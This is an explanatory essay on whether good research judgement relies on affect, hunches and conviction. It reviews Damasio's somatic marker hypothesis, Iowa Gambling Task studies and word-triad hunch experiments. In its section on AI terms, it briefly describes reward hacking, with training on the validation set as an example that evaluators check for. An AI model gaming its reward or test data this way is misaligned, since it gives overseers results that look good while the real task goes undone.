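# Does good research judgement depend on affect-like signals such as conviction and hunches?

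## What does it mean for research judgement to depend on affect?

Research judgement, or research taste, is skill at choosing problems and experiments, and at deciding when to continue or stop, before anyone knows how the work will turn out. Many researchers say they judge partly by feel. They describe being excited by an idea, uneasy about a result, or sensing that a project seems hopeless before they can say why. Psychologists, neuroscientists and, more recently, AI developers have asked whether such feelings influence these choices or only accompany them.

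A biologist has one free month and three possible projects. She could repeat a colleague's surprising experiment with more samples, which would almost certainly yield a publishable answer of modest interest. She could adapt a method that works in mice to zebrafish. Or she could investigate an odd, unexplained reading that appeared twice in last year's data. The evidence doesn't settle which project is best, since the reading might come from a new effect or a dirty instrument. But the third project feels right to her, and she picks it.

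### The parts of research judgement

She makes at least four kinds of decision during the month. One is choosing a problem, which she does when she prefers the odd reading to the other two projects. *How To Choose a Good Scientific Problem* (Alon, 2009) sorts candidate problems along two axes, feasibility and interest. The repeat study does well on feasibility and the odd reading on interest, but the two axes alone don't determine how much of one she should trade for the other. New students and postdocs in Alon's lab must wait three months before committing to a problem, whereas her single month has to cover the other decisions too.

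Next she has to choose an experiment. She could clean the instrument and measure again, or run the same samples on a different machine. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, considers a small trial experiment worth running only if nobody could safely have guessed the result beforehand and the researcher's own forecast of it is good enough to base decisions on. The first condition rules out spending a week confirming what everyone would have guessed, however careful the lab work.

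Then she has to interpret the result. If the odd reading comes back at half its earlier size, it could be a real but weak effect or a fading artefact. In the third week, with two results in favour and one against, she must decide whether to stop.

A researcher can be good at one of these kinds of judgement and poor at another. She will know within days whether an experiment was informative, but perhaps only after years whether the problem was worth working on. If experience trains the feelings behind these judgements, her feelings about experiments get far more training than her feelings about problems.

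Some writers define the term more broadly than others. *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) uses it only for the ability to choose good problems. *IdeaTaste* (2026), which compares the choices of AI systems with those of human research communities, adds judging what to read and which methods to try. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, include designing experiments and interpreting their results, and contrast these with implementation, meaning writing and debugging code and running the experiments. The broad definition suits a question about feelings better, because a feeling might help with one part of the job and harm another.

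Research taste is better defined as a skill than as intuition, because calling it a skill leaves open how skilled people exercise it. LessWrong's *Research Taste*, an entry on a discussion site about reasoning and AI, equates taste with "the intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry". That wording makes good taste depend on intuition by definition, so no experiment could show otherwise.

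Researchers also make these judgements before they know the outcome. The biologist may have chosen well on what she knew even if the odd reading proves to be dirt, and she may have been lucky if it proves to be a discovery. One project is therefore weak evidence of anyone's judgement. Assessing it requires a series of choices, or a comparison with what other competent people would have chosen from the same information.

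### Affect, hunches, conviction and calibration

Affect covers states with a positive or negative tone and some degree of arousal. Excitement, for example, is pleasant and high in arousal, while boredom is unpleasant and low in arousal. *The Relationship Between Uncertainty and Affect* uses these two dimensions and distinguishes affect in this sense from moods, which are diffuse, last longer and need no particular cause, and from emotions, which are discrete states such as anger. Burnett (2023), however, notes in *Emotions* that science still has no accepted definition of emotion, though most researchers agree on tone, arousal and motivational intensity, which is how strongly the state pushes a person to do something. *Conscious experience and emotion* describes "core affect", the background of pleasantness and energy that a person always has, as a continuous assessment of one's current state.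 On that description, affect is already a kind of evaluation, which is why it could guide choices.

A hunch is a leaning towards an answer or a direction that its holder cannot yet justify. Older writing often uses the word more narrowly. The magazine International Photographer (1935) reported on a survey of scientists by R. A. Baker and Washington Platt, in which Baker defined a hunch as "a unifying or clarifying idea which springs into consciousness suddenly" and solves a problem of intense interest. A hunch in this sense is a finished answer, typically reached after long study, whereas the biologist has only a sense of where to look. People use the same word for both, but evidence that sudden solutions tend to be right would not show that a sense of where to look also tends to be right.

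Conviction is strong confidence in a line of work that persists through setbacks. It need not begin as a hunch, since someone can also reach it by reasoning. In *The role of conviction and narrative in decision-making under radical uncertainty*, Tuckett and Nikolic (2017) study how people become convinced enough to act when they cannot list the possible outcomes or give each a probability. Their main example is fund managers, who must also hold on to an investment while doubtful news comes in. The biologist is in a similar position, because nobody can list everything that an odd reading might turn out to be, and she too will have to keep going through a bad second week.

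Where people can put numbers on their confidence, one can check its calibration: the match between stated confidence and how often they are right. If the biologist gives many projects a 70 per cent chance and about 70 in every 100 of them work out, she is well calibrated at that level. In symbols, perfect calibration means

P(success | stated confidence = p) = p

for every value of p that she uses. This is less than it seems. Suppose that three projects in ten succeed. Someone who says "30 per cent" about every project is then perfectly calibrated and has no way of choosing between them. A good chooser also needs confidence that runs higher for the projects that will succeed. Kanke therefore asks AI systems for two things about the experiments they propose: the probability that each will pass a threshold fixed beforehand, and a ranking by how much each is worth pursuing. A feeling comes with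 no number attached, so anyone who wants to test conviction in this way must first get people to state one.

### A feeling and the information it carries

The third project might feel right to the biologist for at least two reasons, and the feeling might be exactly the same in either case. She may have seen dozens of odd readings in ten years in the lab, and this one resembles those that led to findings, although she could not list the resemblances. Or she may be in a good mood because the sun is out and a journal has just accepted her last paper.

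In *Feelings-as-Information Theory*, Schwarz (2010) bases a theory of judgement on this difference. Feelings that the object of judgement produces ("integral" feelings) carry valid information, while feelings from an unrelated source such as the weather ("incidental" feelings) can mislead. On this theory, people are more sensitive to what they feel than to where the feeling came from, so they easily mistake a good mood caused by sunshine for a sign that a project is promising. Even the valid information in an integral feeling, according to Schwarz, is about the person's own response to the object. If the biologist is thrilled because the odd reading could make her famous, her feeling is integral to the project but is little evidence of whether the effect exists.

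A researcher can also get the information in a hunch without having the feeling. Suppose a retired colleague, who watched the same dozens of odd readings come and go, writes "7 out of 10" on a slip of paper and offers no explanation. The biologist now has much of the information her own hunch would have given her, and she can act on it without feeling anything.

It is harder to say whether the slip could replace the feeling. *The complementary role of affect-based and cognitive heuristics to make decisions* repeats Peters's list of four functions that affect has when people form preferences. It serves as information, as a spotlight that picks out some facts over others, as a motivator, and as a common currency for comparing unlike things. The slip supplies information, and its score out of ten works reasonably well as a common currency. But it would not have drawn her attention to the odd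 reading in the first place, and it will not motivate her to work. So anyone who claims that something else can do what a feeling does has to specify which of these functions they mean.

An affect-like signal here means any quick overall evaluation that guides choices and comes without stated reasons, whether or not anyone feels it. The biologist's hunch and the number on the slip are both examples. A functional analogue is a state in another system that has the same function as a human feeling, whether or not that system experiences anything.

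### Three claims about dependence

People who say that good research judgement depends on affect may be making one of three claims. The human claim is that affect helps people choose. The functional claim is that any good chooser, human or not, needs a quick evaluative signal that serves the same function as affect does in people. The feeling claim is that such a signal works only if someone feels it or a body produces it. People arguing about intuition in science often start from evidence for one of these claims and end by asserting another.

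The claim about humans is causal, meaning that the biologist would choose worse without her excitement and unease. It could hold for choosing problems but not for deciding to stop. Scientists' recollections alone cannot establish it, because excitement also comes before bad projects and people remember the good ones. Better evidence comes from interfering with the feeling while keeping the options the same. Researchers can study people whose emotional responses are weakened by illness or injury, as they have done to test Damasio's theory that experience marks the options people imagine with bodily feelings ("somatic markers"). They can also give people an outside explanation for what they feel, such as an oppressive room, and see whether their judgement shifts, as Schwarz and a colleague did with moods. If choices stay just as good without the feeling, it was only accompanying them, and if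 they improve, it was making them worse.

The functional claim applies to more than people, and the argument for it starts from the fact that time is limited. The biologist could spend her month writing out every consideration for and against each project and never run an experiment. Even to write them out, she needs some way to judge which considerations to include and when to stop. If she used another explicit analysis to decide that, the new analysis would raise the same questions, so at some point she has to rely on an evaluation that comes without its reasons.

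One objection is that the shortage is a fact about her circumstances. If each of the three projects took only an afternoon, she could run them all and would need no hunch about any of them. Another is that she might follow fixed rules, such as a checklist for scoring projects and a date for stopping, and do as well as colleagues who go by feel. The functional claim therefore has to be about researchers with limited time and money. It can also be false, provided that "affect-like signal" is not stretched to cover every way of ranking options. A score sheet that lists the reasons for each score is not an affect-like signal, so the claim would fail if researchers who used nothing else did as well as the rest under the same limits.

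Data on people cannot settle whether good research judgement depends on affect, because people already have affect. Answering the question requires theory about what a system needs to make choices, and artificial systems from which researchers can remove an affect-like signal to see whether the choices get worse. The obvious candidate for such a signal is a value function, a learned estimate of the future reward to expect from the present situation.

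The functional claim can be true while the feeling claim is false. Imagine a program that has learned from the records of ten thousand finished projects to give any new proposal a single score, without reasons. The program has no body and no experiences, but it picks projects as well as the biologist does. Suppose also that every chooser of limited means who lacks a signal of this kind chooses badly. The functional claim would then be true, because such choosers need the signal to choose well, and the feeling claim would be false, because the program chooses well without feeling anything. The functional claim concerns only what a signal does, so someone who accepts it needs a further argument for the feeling claim, which concerns what sort of thing the signal is. One such argument would be that no unfelt score could ever play the motivating part.

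The human claim is independent of both. People might rely on affect because they have poor memories and little time, while some other chooser could manage without anything like it. Or the biologist's quick evaluation might be pattern recognition that she does not feel, with the excitement coming a second later. The functional claim could then still be true even though the human claim would be false.

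The feeling claim contains two ideas, "felt" and "bodily", and one can be true without the other. *The Arithmetic of Emotion* defines affect as a quality of goodness or badness that a person may have "with or without consciousness". *Music Listening and Homeostatic Regulation* quotes Lindquist and colleagues' definition of affect as representing changes in the body that people sometimes, but not always, experience as pleasure or displeasure. On either definition, affect could influence the biologist without her noticing. Evidence on the bodily version is fairly easy to imagine, and could come from people whose brains receive less information from the body and from systems that have no body. The felt version is much harder to test. People who chose well before they could report any feeling would count against it, although a sceptic can always say that they felt something and failed to report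 it. A machine that chose well would count against it only if the machine felt nothing, which we can't tell from how well it chooses.

### Terms from AI research

The evidence from machines concerns language models and AI agents. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a piece of text, then trained further to answer questions and carry out instructions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "AI agent" for a system that can make plans to achieve goals, work through tasks with several steps and uncertain outcomes, and act on its surroundings, for example by creating files, with little or no human oversight. Many current agents consist of a language model plus software that lets it use tools. An agent deciding which of three possible experiments to run within its computing budget faces a choice similar to the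 biologist's.

In reinforcement learning, a system tries things, a scoring rule rates the results, and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. The score, or reward, is only a proxy for what the designers want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes reward hacking as maximising this proxy while degrading or bypassing the real objective. One violation that Jaffe and Sherburn check for is training on the validation set, the data that a task reserves for checking progress. A model trained on those data will score well on them even if it has learned nothing useful.

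Alignment research is work on making AI systems act as intended and checking that they do. *Can we safely automate alignment research* divides it into empirical work, which resembles ordinary science with experiments and results, and conceptual work, which people evaluate mainly by thinking about it. A researcher with a hunch about a conceptual question may have no measurement to check it against, whereas the biologist can clean her instrument and measure again.

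## Does losing emotional signals make people choose badly?

If affect helps people choose, people who lose it should choose worse. The neurologist Antonio Damasio studied patients who seemed to fit that prediction. After damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobes above the eye sockets, they reasoned well in tests but managed their lives badly. Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis is that they did so because they lacked a bodily signal. Psychologists have tested this for three decades, mostly with a single card game. The patients do play the game badly, but it is much less clear that a missing bodily signal is the reason. Some people whose brains receive very little feedback from their bodies play it well.

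### From a bad outcome to a gut feeling

Suppose the biologist once spent four months on a single odd reading, and her whole lab saw the result fail. Her stomach tightened, her heart sped up and her palms sweated. On Damasio's account, her brain then linked that bodily state to the kind of project that caused it. Years later, when she considers another project that depends on one odd reading, part of that state returns before she has analysed anything. This unpleasant state is the somatic marker, and it pushes her away from the project. A project that resembled an old success would bring back a pleasant state and draw her towards it.

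Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence (2006), in *The somatic marker hypothesis*, describe two further functions that Damasio attributes to markers. A marker helps to keep an option in attention and working memory. It also narrows the options, so that only the promising ones get a full analysis of costs and benefits. Reasoning still has a large role in Damasio's account, but he argues that it goes badly when nothing has narrowed the options first. A person may experience the marker as a gut feeling or may not notice it.

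A marker can arise by two routes. In the "body loop", the body changes and sends signals about the change to the brain. In the "as-if" loop, the brain simulates the change without waiting for the body. Sun, Ueno and Narumoto (2022) write in *Brain Neural Underpinnings of Interoception and Decision-Making in Alzheimer's Disease* that something pleasant or nasty in front of a person triggers the body loop, mainly through the amygdala, while the memory or thought of such a thing triggers the as-if loop through the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. According to *Unconscious knowledge*, the brain bypasses the body more often than not.

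The as-if loop makes the hypothesis more plausible, because the body doesn't have to react before every decision. It also makes the hypothesis harder to test, because a person whose brain gets no signals from the body could still have markers. A marker that doesn't involve the body is a learned evaluation that comes without its reasons, like the retired colleague's "7 out of 10" on a slip of paper.

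### The patient EVR

The patient EVR, also known as Elliot, lost his ventromedial prefrontal cortex on both sides, along with some related areas, to a brain tumour. Afterwards he could not plan ahead, and he chose unsuitable friends, business partners and activities. Yet his intelligence was normal, and better than normal on many tests. Dunn and colleagues list working memory, attention, estimation and even social knowledge among the abilities that Damasio's laboratory at the University of Iowa found intact. But the laboratory also found that EVR and others with similar damage had trouble expressing emotion and experiencing feelings. Damasio concluded that the emotional loss was causing the bad decisions.

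Patients like this either put off deciding almost endlessly or pick something that other people would dismiss at once. Both failures fit the idea that nothing is narrowing their options, and the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever has used a case of this kind to make a point about machines. But EVR also lost whatever else the damaged tissue does, so his case shows emotional loss and bad decisions occurring together without showing that one caused the other. The two problems also don't always occur together. Dunn and colleagues describe another patient, RMB, with damage to nearby parts of the left frontal lobe. RMB reacted normally to emotional pictures, in both self-reports and bodily measurements, but still did badly at the card game that Damasio's group had devised to test the hypothesis.

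### The Iowa Gambling Task

In that game, the Iowa Gambling Task, a player gets $2,000 in play money and four decks that look the same. She turns over one card at a time from any deck and tries to win as much as possible. The experimenter tells her that some decks are worse than others, but not that the game ends after 100 cards. Every card pays something, and some also carry a loss. *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data* (Chiu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) lists the first ten cards of each deck.

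| Deck | Win on every card | Losses within ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $150, $300, $200, $250 and $350 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | $1,250, once | −$250 |
| C | $50 | $50, five times | +$250 |
| D | $50 | $250, once | +$250 |

Ten cards from deck A or B pay $1,000 and cost $1,250, an average loss of $25 a card. Ten from deck C or D pay $500 and cost $250, an average gain of $25 a card. A good player therefore has to give up the larger wins in A and B.

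Deck B is particularly misleading because its first eight cards leave the player $800 up, and then the ninth loses them $1,250. Until then, preferring B is a sensible response to the evidence, which is why Dunn and colleagues object to scoring early draws from the bad decks as poor decisions.

The first experiment compared six patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage with 44 healthy people. The healthy players gradually moved to decks C and D. The patients kept preferring A and B to the end, and EVR, who took the test several times, never learned. In a later version, the Iowa group reversed the payoffs, so the good decks had heavier immediate losses but even larger delayed wins. Patients did badly at that too, which suggests that they had trouble with delayed consequences in general, not simply a weakness for big rewards.

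To look for the markers, the group measured skin conductance, a rough index of arousal that rises with sympathetic nervous system activity. Seven patients and twelve healthy people were measured as they played. Everyone responded after wins and losses. Only the healthy players also began to respond in the seconds before they drew a card, and they responded more strongly before drawing from the bad decks.

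In 1997 the group also argued that these signals guide people before they know what they are doing. Ten healthy players and six patients stopped at intervals to say what they thought was going on. The healthy players had a hunch about the decks by the fiftieth card on average and a clear idea by about the eightieth, but their skin responses and choices seemed to shift earlier. Three of the healthy players played normally without ever getting a clear idea, while half of the patients got one and still chose badly.

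That last result is the most interesting one for the hypothesis because it separates knowing which deck is better from choosing it, but it is based on three people. The evidence for the early bodily warning was also weaker than its fame suggests. Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, point out that the difference in skin response between good and bad decks in the 1997 experiment was never statistically significant.

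### What players know, and when

The Iowa group had asked its players two open questions, about what they knew of the game and how they felt about it. People often know more than they say in answer to such questions. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, therefore put the original questions to twenty healthy players and gave another twenty a detailed questionnaire. The second group rated each deck from −10 to 10, estimated what it paid on average and named the deck they would keep if they could have only one.

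Players who chose well could nearly always report enough knowledge to explain their choices, and many had some of that knowledge after only twenty cards. They identified the good decks more reliably than they chose from them. If players already know which decks are bad, that knowledge could produce both their good choices and their sweating.

Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, replied that Maia and McClelland had repeated only part of the experiment, leaving out the patients and the skin conductance measurements. They also said that their central claim was that emotional signals assist thinking, and that the hypothesis had never depended on those signals being unconscious. *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* agrees, arguing that critics wrongly expect the signals to be unconscious or to replace reasoning. Dunn and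 colleagues see the 2005 reply as a retreat from the group's earlier emphasis on unconscious signals.

The reply does save the hypothesis, since Damasio had allowed for conscious markers from the start, but it leaves the experiment as weak support for it. The card game seemed a good test because players supposedly could not work it out and had to go by feel. If they can work it out, playing well is weak evidence that feelings guided their choices.

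There is also some doubt about how well anyone plays. Chiu and colleagues counted the cards drawn from each deck in Maia and McClelland's data.

| Deck | Average draws, original questions | Average draws, detailed questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| A (bad) | 14.40 | 14.50 |
| B (bad) | 27.00 | 21.95 |
| C (good) | 30.65 | 30.95 |
| D (good) | 27.95 | 32.60 |

These players took about 59 or 64 cards from the good decks, compared with the 50 expected from choosing at random. They had mostly learned to avoid deck A, which has frequent losses. With the original questions, they drew from the bad deck B about as often as from the good deck D. Chiu and colleagues conclude that people follow how often a deck wins or loses, and that neither hidden emotion nor explicit knowledge gives them foresight in this game.

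That seems slightly too strong. The totals include the early part of the game, when B is ahead. And people who filled in the detailed questionnaire drew significantly more from D than from B. Both decks lose once in ten cards, so how often a deck loses can't alone explain their choices. Chiu and colleagues suspect that the questions drew attention to B's one huge loss. Still, if healthy players barely distinguish B from D, bodily signals can't be helping them much to judge B.

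Maia and McClelland had not recorded bodily signals, so such signals could still have come before the knowledge they found. Fernie and Tunney repeated the experiment while measuring skin responses. Thirty-two people, mostly postgraduates, played for real money. Most had enough knowledge to guide their choices by about the fortieth card. Before that point, their skin responses did not differ between good and bad decks. The five players who never showed such knowledge chose between good and bad decks at close to chance.

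This is decent evidence that people can learn the game without an early bodily warning, or at least without one that electrodes on the fingers can detect. It is weaker evidence about whether the bodily signal or the knowledge comes first. Skin responses before a draw didn't differ between the decks even after players gained knowledge, so there was no signal whose timing could be compared with that of knowledge. With 32 participants, the study could easily have missed a small signal. Fernie and Tunney also had to use different standards to decide when knowledge had appeared in the two questionnaire groups, because the open questions drew out much less of it.

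### What the skin response might mean

If healthy people do sweat more before drawing from a bad deck, they might be sensing that the deck loses money or reacting to the larger stakes, since the bad decks, A and B, have the biggest wins as well as the biggest losses. In an experiment that Dunn and colleagues review, Tomb and colleagues separated these explanations by moving the large wins and losses to the good decks. Players still preferred the good decks, but now they sweated more before drawing from them.

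Damasio replied that markers can also be positive, so the stronger response may have been attracting players. That could be true, but if more sweat can mean either "avoid this" or "take this", an experimenter cannot tell from skin conductance which one a marker signalled. Other laboratories have also found that skin conductance distinguishes poorly between pleasant and unpleasant states.

The timing of the skin responses also makes them hard to interpret. Researchers assign each response to the deck the player then chose. But a player may think about deck A, feel uneasy and take a card from C instead, and researchers would then record a successful warning about A as a response to C. The strong responses before draws from A and B would then be the warnings that failed. Alternatively, the player may have already decided on A and be bracing for the result. Experimenters who gave monkeys a simplified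 version of the task found skin responses after the decision, while the animals were waiting for their reward.

Two other experiments in the same review make it harder to treat the response as the cause of good play. Crone and colleagues tested 96 students on a modified version of the task and divided them into good, moderate and poor players. Only the good players responded more strongly before drawing from bad decks, although the moderate players had also learned the game. Hinson and colleagues had players remember a string of digits during a harder version of the task, and both their choices and their anticipatory responses got worse. Working memory may therefore contribute to both, in which case the response could accompany good choices without causing them.

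### People with little feedback from the body

A better test would interrupt the bodily signal and leave the rest of the person intact, which illness and injury sometimes roughly do. In pure autonomic failure, the nerves that control heart rate, sweating and other automatic responses degenerate, so the body largely stops producing the changes that would make up a marker. In 2004, Heims and colleagues gave the Iowa task to six people with this condition. Dunn and colleagues report that these patients drew from the good decks significantly more often than the comparison group did.

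A group of six could be too small to reveal a deficit, but these six people did better than the comparison group. North and O'Carroll had already found no deficit in people whose spinal cords were severed at the neck. By contrast, the Iowa group reported mild impairment in 20 people with peripheral neuropathy, which reduces the signals reaching the brain from the body. That work had appeared only as conference abstracts by the time of Dunn and colleagues' review.

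Defenders of the hypothesis respond to the negative results by pointing out that people with autonomic failure still get feedback from their muscles, and people with spinal injuries still get it from their faces and hormones. They add that both groups may rely on the as-if loop after years of living with the condition. Brain scans of 15 people with autonomic failure weaken this last answer somewhat, because they showed less grey matter in two regions that represent the state of the body, where the as-if loop is thought to partly operate. But Dunn and colleagues make a fair broader complaint that no patient loses every bodily channel and the as-if loop too, so almost any result can be made to fit the hypothesis.

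Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, argues that using bodily reactions to make choices would be inefficient and noisy. The brain must judge a deck good or bad before the body can react to it. It would then have to turn that judgement into a change in heartbeat or sweating and measure the change before acting. In Rolls's theory, the orbitofrontal cortex, on the underside of the frontal lobes, computes how rewarding something is and passes that value to regions that choose actions, and bodily reactions such as a racing heart are by-products that don't affect the choice.

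This is a good argument against the body loop and a weaker one against the as-if loop, which bypasses the body. Rolls thinks it unlikely that emotional decisions need activity in the brain's body maps, but concedes that patients with more damage to those areas report larger changes in their emotions. The damage may also have cut connections to the nearby orbitofrontal cortex, so these cases don't show whether emotional decisions need the body maps.

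In Rolls's theory, rewards and punishments produce emotional states, which guide people towards goals. He and Damasio agree that the brain attaches learned values to options, but disagree about whether those values have to pass through the body or a model of it. If Rolls is right, damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex could make someone choose badly by destroying their ability to value options, and the missing sweat response would be another result of that loss.

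### Changing one's mind about a deck

The patients' failure may have less to do with emotion than with the order of the cards. Because deck B starts with eight wins, a player has to learn that it is good and then unlearn it, which psychologists call reversal learning. Fellows and Farah shuffled the decks so that the bad ones no longer looked good at the start, and patients with ventromedial damage then played about as well as the comparison group. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* (Wright and Rakow, 2023) describes this result and the Iowa group's response, which is that a marker might be what makes a person stop drawing from a deck that has gone bad.

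Reversal learning doesn't fully explain performance on the standard game either, because someone who is poor at reversals can still do well at it. Turnbull and colleagues had people with schizophrenia play the standard game and then changed which decks were good. The patients with the most severe negative symptoms played the first 100 cards about as well as healthy people, but were close to chance after the changes.

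Wright and Rakow tested the "stop signal" idea directly. In their first experiment, 36 players chose between two machines, winning or losing 10 points each round. One machine gave them a 50 per cent chance of winning throughout. The other gave them a 70 per cent chance for 40 rounds and then, without warning, only 30 per cent. Its average value dropped from +4 to −4 points per round, while the steady machine's stayed at zero. A second experiment, with another 36 people, ran for 200 rounds and switched the odds back after round 120.

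People learned quickly at first, choosing the better machine about 14 times out of 20 in rounds 21 to 40. After the machines switched which was better, people adapted slowly. In the last 20 rounds, they still chose the better machine only about half the time in the first experiment and about 12 times out of 20 in the second. If bodily signals were helping, skin responses should have increased before people chose whichever machine was currently worse. That happened only in the opening phase of the first experiment, and the effect disappeared once Wright and Rakow accounted for how long people had been playing.

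Wright and Rakow acknowledge that their players saw on every round what the other machine would have paid, so they could compare the machines directly and may have had less use for a stored feeling about either one. The result counts against markers as a general mechanism for decisions under uncertainty, but it doesn't rule them out where feedback is poorer.

### Averages and single choices

*Sweating the small stuff* (Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues, 2019) combined 15 studies of healthy people playing the Iowa task, with 1,147 participants in total. The correlation between anticipatory skin response and performance was .22, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from .17 to .27. Differences in skin response therefore account for roughly 5 per cent of the variation in how well people play (.22 squared is about .05). Results were reasonably consistent across the studies, and Simonovic and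 colleagues found no sign of publication bias.

They also tested whether people respond more strongly before drawing from bad decks than from good ones, which is closer to what Damasio's group had originally claimed. The correlation was only .10, from eight studies with 678 people, and publication bias was likely. Two studies, each with twelve participants, reported correlations of .73 and .77, while the other six ranged from −.06 to .22. The largest study, with 445 people, found a correlation of .09.

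So the skin response is probably linked to good play, but only weakly. A somatic marker, though, is supposed to act on one person at one moment, and Duplessis-Marcotte, Caron and Marin (2025) argue in *Unlocking new insights into the somatic marker hypothesis with multilevel logistic models* that most of the field has not tested this. The usual method reduces each player's 100 skin responses to one figure and their 100 choices to another, then compares players. This can show that people who sweat more play better, but not that a person plays better at the moments when she sweats more.

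The pattern across people can even be the opposite of the pattern within each person. People who care about the game may sweat more throughout and also play better because they are paying attention, yet each of them might sweat most just before taking a reckless card. Inferring the second pattern from the first is the ecological fallacy, which means drawing conclusions about individual events from averages over groups.

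The criticism applies a little less well to the .22 than Duplessis-Marcotte and colleagues suggest. In 14 of the 15 studies that Simonovic and colleagues combined, the skin measure was each person's response before bad decks minus their response before good ones. The subtraction removes some of the effect of being a generally sweaty or attentive player, but not all of it, because people with larger responses tend to have larger differences too. It also still leaves a single number for each person.

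Duplessis-Marcotte and colleagues propose a model that predicts every draw separately and splits the skin response into two parts. Leaving out the terms that let players differ in their starting preference and speed of learning, it looks like this:

log[P(risky) / P(safe)] = b₀ + b₁ × draw number + b₂ × person's average response + b₃ × (response before this draw − person's average response)

"Risky" means a card from deck A or B. The coefficient b₂ captures differences between people. The hypothesis concerns b₃, which captures what happens when someone responds more strongly than they usually do.

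They applied a model of this kind to an existing set of 4,900 draws by 49 people. Differences between people had no clear effect. Within a person, a response one standard deviation above that person's own average raised the odds of taking a risky card by 14 per cent. For someone otherwise equally likely to pick a risky or a safe card, that would raise the chance of a risky card from 50 to about 53 per cent. The effect appeared only in roughly the first 30 draws, although the test for a change over the game was not significant (p = .070).

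People were more likely to take a bad card just after the signal, which is odd if the signal is a warning. Duplessis-Marcotte and colleagues suggest that early responses register risk before the player has learned to heed them, and that later responses may help her choose the safe decks. The first suggestion fits their data, but the second is still a guess, since they found no reliable effect after the first 30 draws. The early responses might instead reflect excitement about a deck that has been paying $100 a card. A trial-by-trial analysis is the right way to test the hypothesis, but so far it has produced only one small effect, which doesn't show people choosing better.

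### From cards to research projects

Even if markers help people choose well in a card game, a researcher would have much less opportunity to acquire good ones. A player of the Iowa task makes 100 choices in a sitting and sees the result of each within seconds. If the biologist finishes two projects a year, she will need fifty years to see the results of 100. The good decks also stay good and the bad ones stay bad throughout the task, whereas each of her projects is different, so a feeling left over from an old project helps her with a new one only if the two are similar in the ways that matter.

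The biologist also learns less about the options she turned down. Wright and Rakow's players learned on every round what the other machine would have paid. If she drops the zebrafish project, she will probably never find out whether it would have worked unless somebody else does it, so her feelings about zebrafish can go uncorrected for her entire career.

A researcher finds out much sooner whether her feelings about an experiment were right than whether her feelings about a problem were. Choosing a problem is like drawing from deck B in the Iowa gambling task, which pays well until a large loss on the ninth card, except that the loss comes several years later. A line of work may produce a steady run of publishable results before a failed replication wipes them out, and feelings formed during the early successes would incline her to carry on.

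The card game also doesn't test the part of Damasio's theory that matters most for choosing a research problem. Markers are supposed to cut an unmanageable number of possibilities down to a few worth thinking about, but the experimenter has already narrowed the card player's options to four decks. EVR's difficulties with planning and choosing business partners look more like the biologist's situation, because nobody had listed his options for him. Such difficulties remain the best reason to think that losing this kind of signal could harm research judgement, but the evidence comes from a handful of patients who also lost a good deal of brain tissue. In addition, about one healthy adult in five plays the Iowa task badly, presumably without having EVR's problems in daily life.

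## How often are hunches and feelings of insight right?

Players of the Iowa Gambling Task can often work out which decks pay, so their good choices are weak evidence about hunches. Psychologists study hunches more directly with puzzles whose answers people can partly sense before they can state them. Experimenters know the answers, so they can count how often hunches are right. Hunches on these puzzles are modestly more accurate than chance. Sudden feelings of insight also accompany right answers more often than wrong ones, but experimenters can deliberately induce them for wrong answers.

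### Sensing a link between three words

In a task that Bowers and colleagues devised in 1990, people see sets of three words, judge whether a fourth word links each set, and then try to name that word. For example, SEA links SALT, DEEP and FOAM, but no word links DREAM, BALL and BOOK. The interesting trials are those in which someone senses a link but can't name it, because that person has only a hunch.

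Bowers and colleagues explained such hunches in two stages. Each word activates whatever the person associates with it, and in a linked triad the activation converges on one word. At first that word is active enough to sway a judgement but not to come to mind. Once its activation crosses a threshold, the person can name the word.

Zander, Horr and colleagues (2015), in *Intuitive decision making as a gradual process*, tested the first of these steps. They showed 25 people a triad and then a string of letters, and asked only whether the string was a real word. After linked triads, people recognised the linking word in 759 milliseconds on average, compared with 801 for an unrelated word such as DESK. The advantage disappeared when the string appeared 1.2 seconds after the triad instead of almost immediately. So the linking word seems to become briefly easier to access, even when people aren't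 asked to find a link.

In Zander and colleagues' main experiment, 19 students had four seconds to judge each triad. Among the triads they couldn't solve, they judged 63.6 per cent of the linked triads to be linked (the hit rate) and 48.8 per cent of the unlinked triads to be linked (the false-alarm rate). The hit rate means little by itself, since a person who answered "linked" every time would score 100 per cent. People do better than chance only if their hit rate is higher than their false-alarm rate, and here the gap was 14.8 percentage points. Zander and colleagues also compared each rate with 33.3 per cent, because there were three possible answers. That comparison isn't much use, because the false-alarm rate also counts as above chance by that standard.

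Some of the hits came from students who thought they knew the linking word but had the wrong one in mind. When Zander and colleagues counted only the trials on which students said they couldn't name a link, the rates were 44.7 and 37.2 per cent, and the gap shrank to 7.5 points, though it was still statistically reliable. These were the purest hunches in the experiment, and they were right only slightly more often than guesses would have been.

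### Ease, pleasure and the sense that things fit

Spreading activation could produce these hunches without any affect, but affect plays a part in Topolinski and Strack's fluency-affect model, which *Is it all about the feeling?* summarises. According to the model, people process linked words with slightly more fluency, or ease, than they expected. The unexpected ease gives them a faint, very brief pleasure, which they use to judge that the words belong together. If so, the hunch depends on an affective signal, though it may be too slight for the person to notice.

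Recordings of facial muscle activity fit this account. People's smiling muscles were more active, and their frowning muscles more relaxed, when they read linked triads than when they read unlinked ones. As with sweating in the card game, though, the pleasure might accompany the judgement without causing it.

To test whether ease or pleasure affects these judgements, experimenters have to change one or the other without changing the links between the words. *Intuitive Judgments in Depression and the Role of Processing Fluency* (Remmers, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) describes several earlier experiments that tried this. People were more likely to call a triad of words linked if it stood out sharply from its background, if the words were pleasant, or if the experimenter had just flashed a positive facial expression too briefly for them to notice. The pleasant words and positive expressions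 increased "linked" answers whether or not a link existed.

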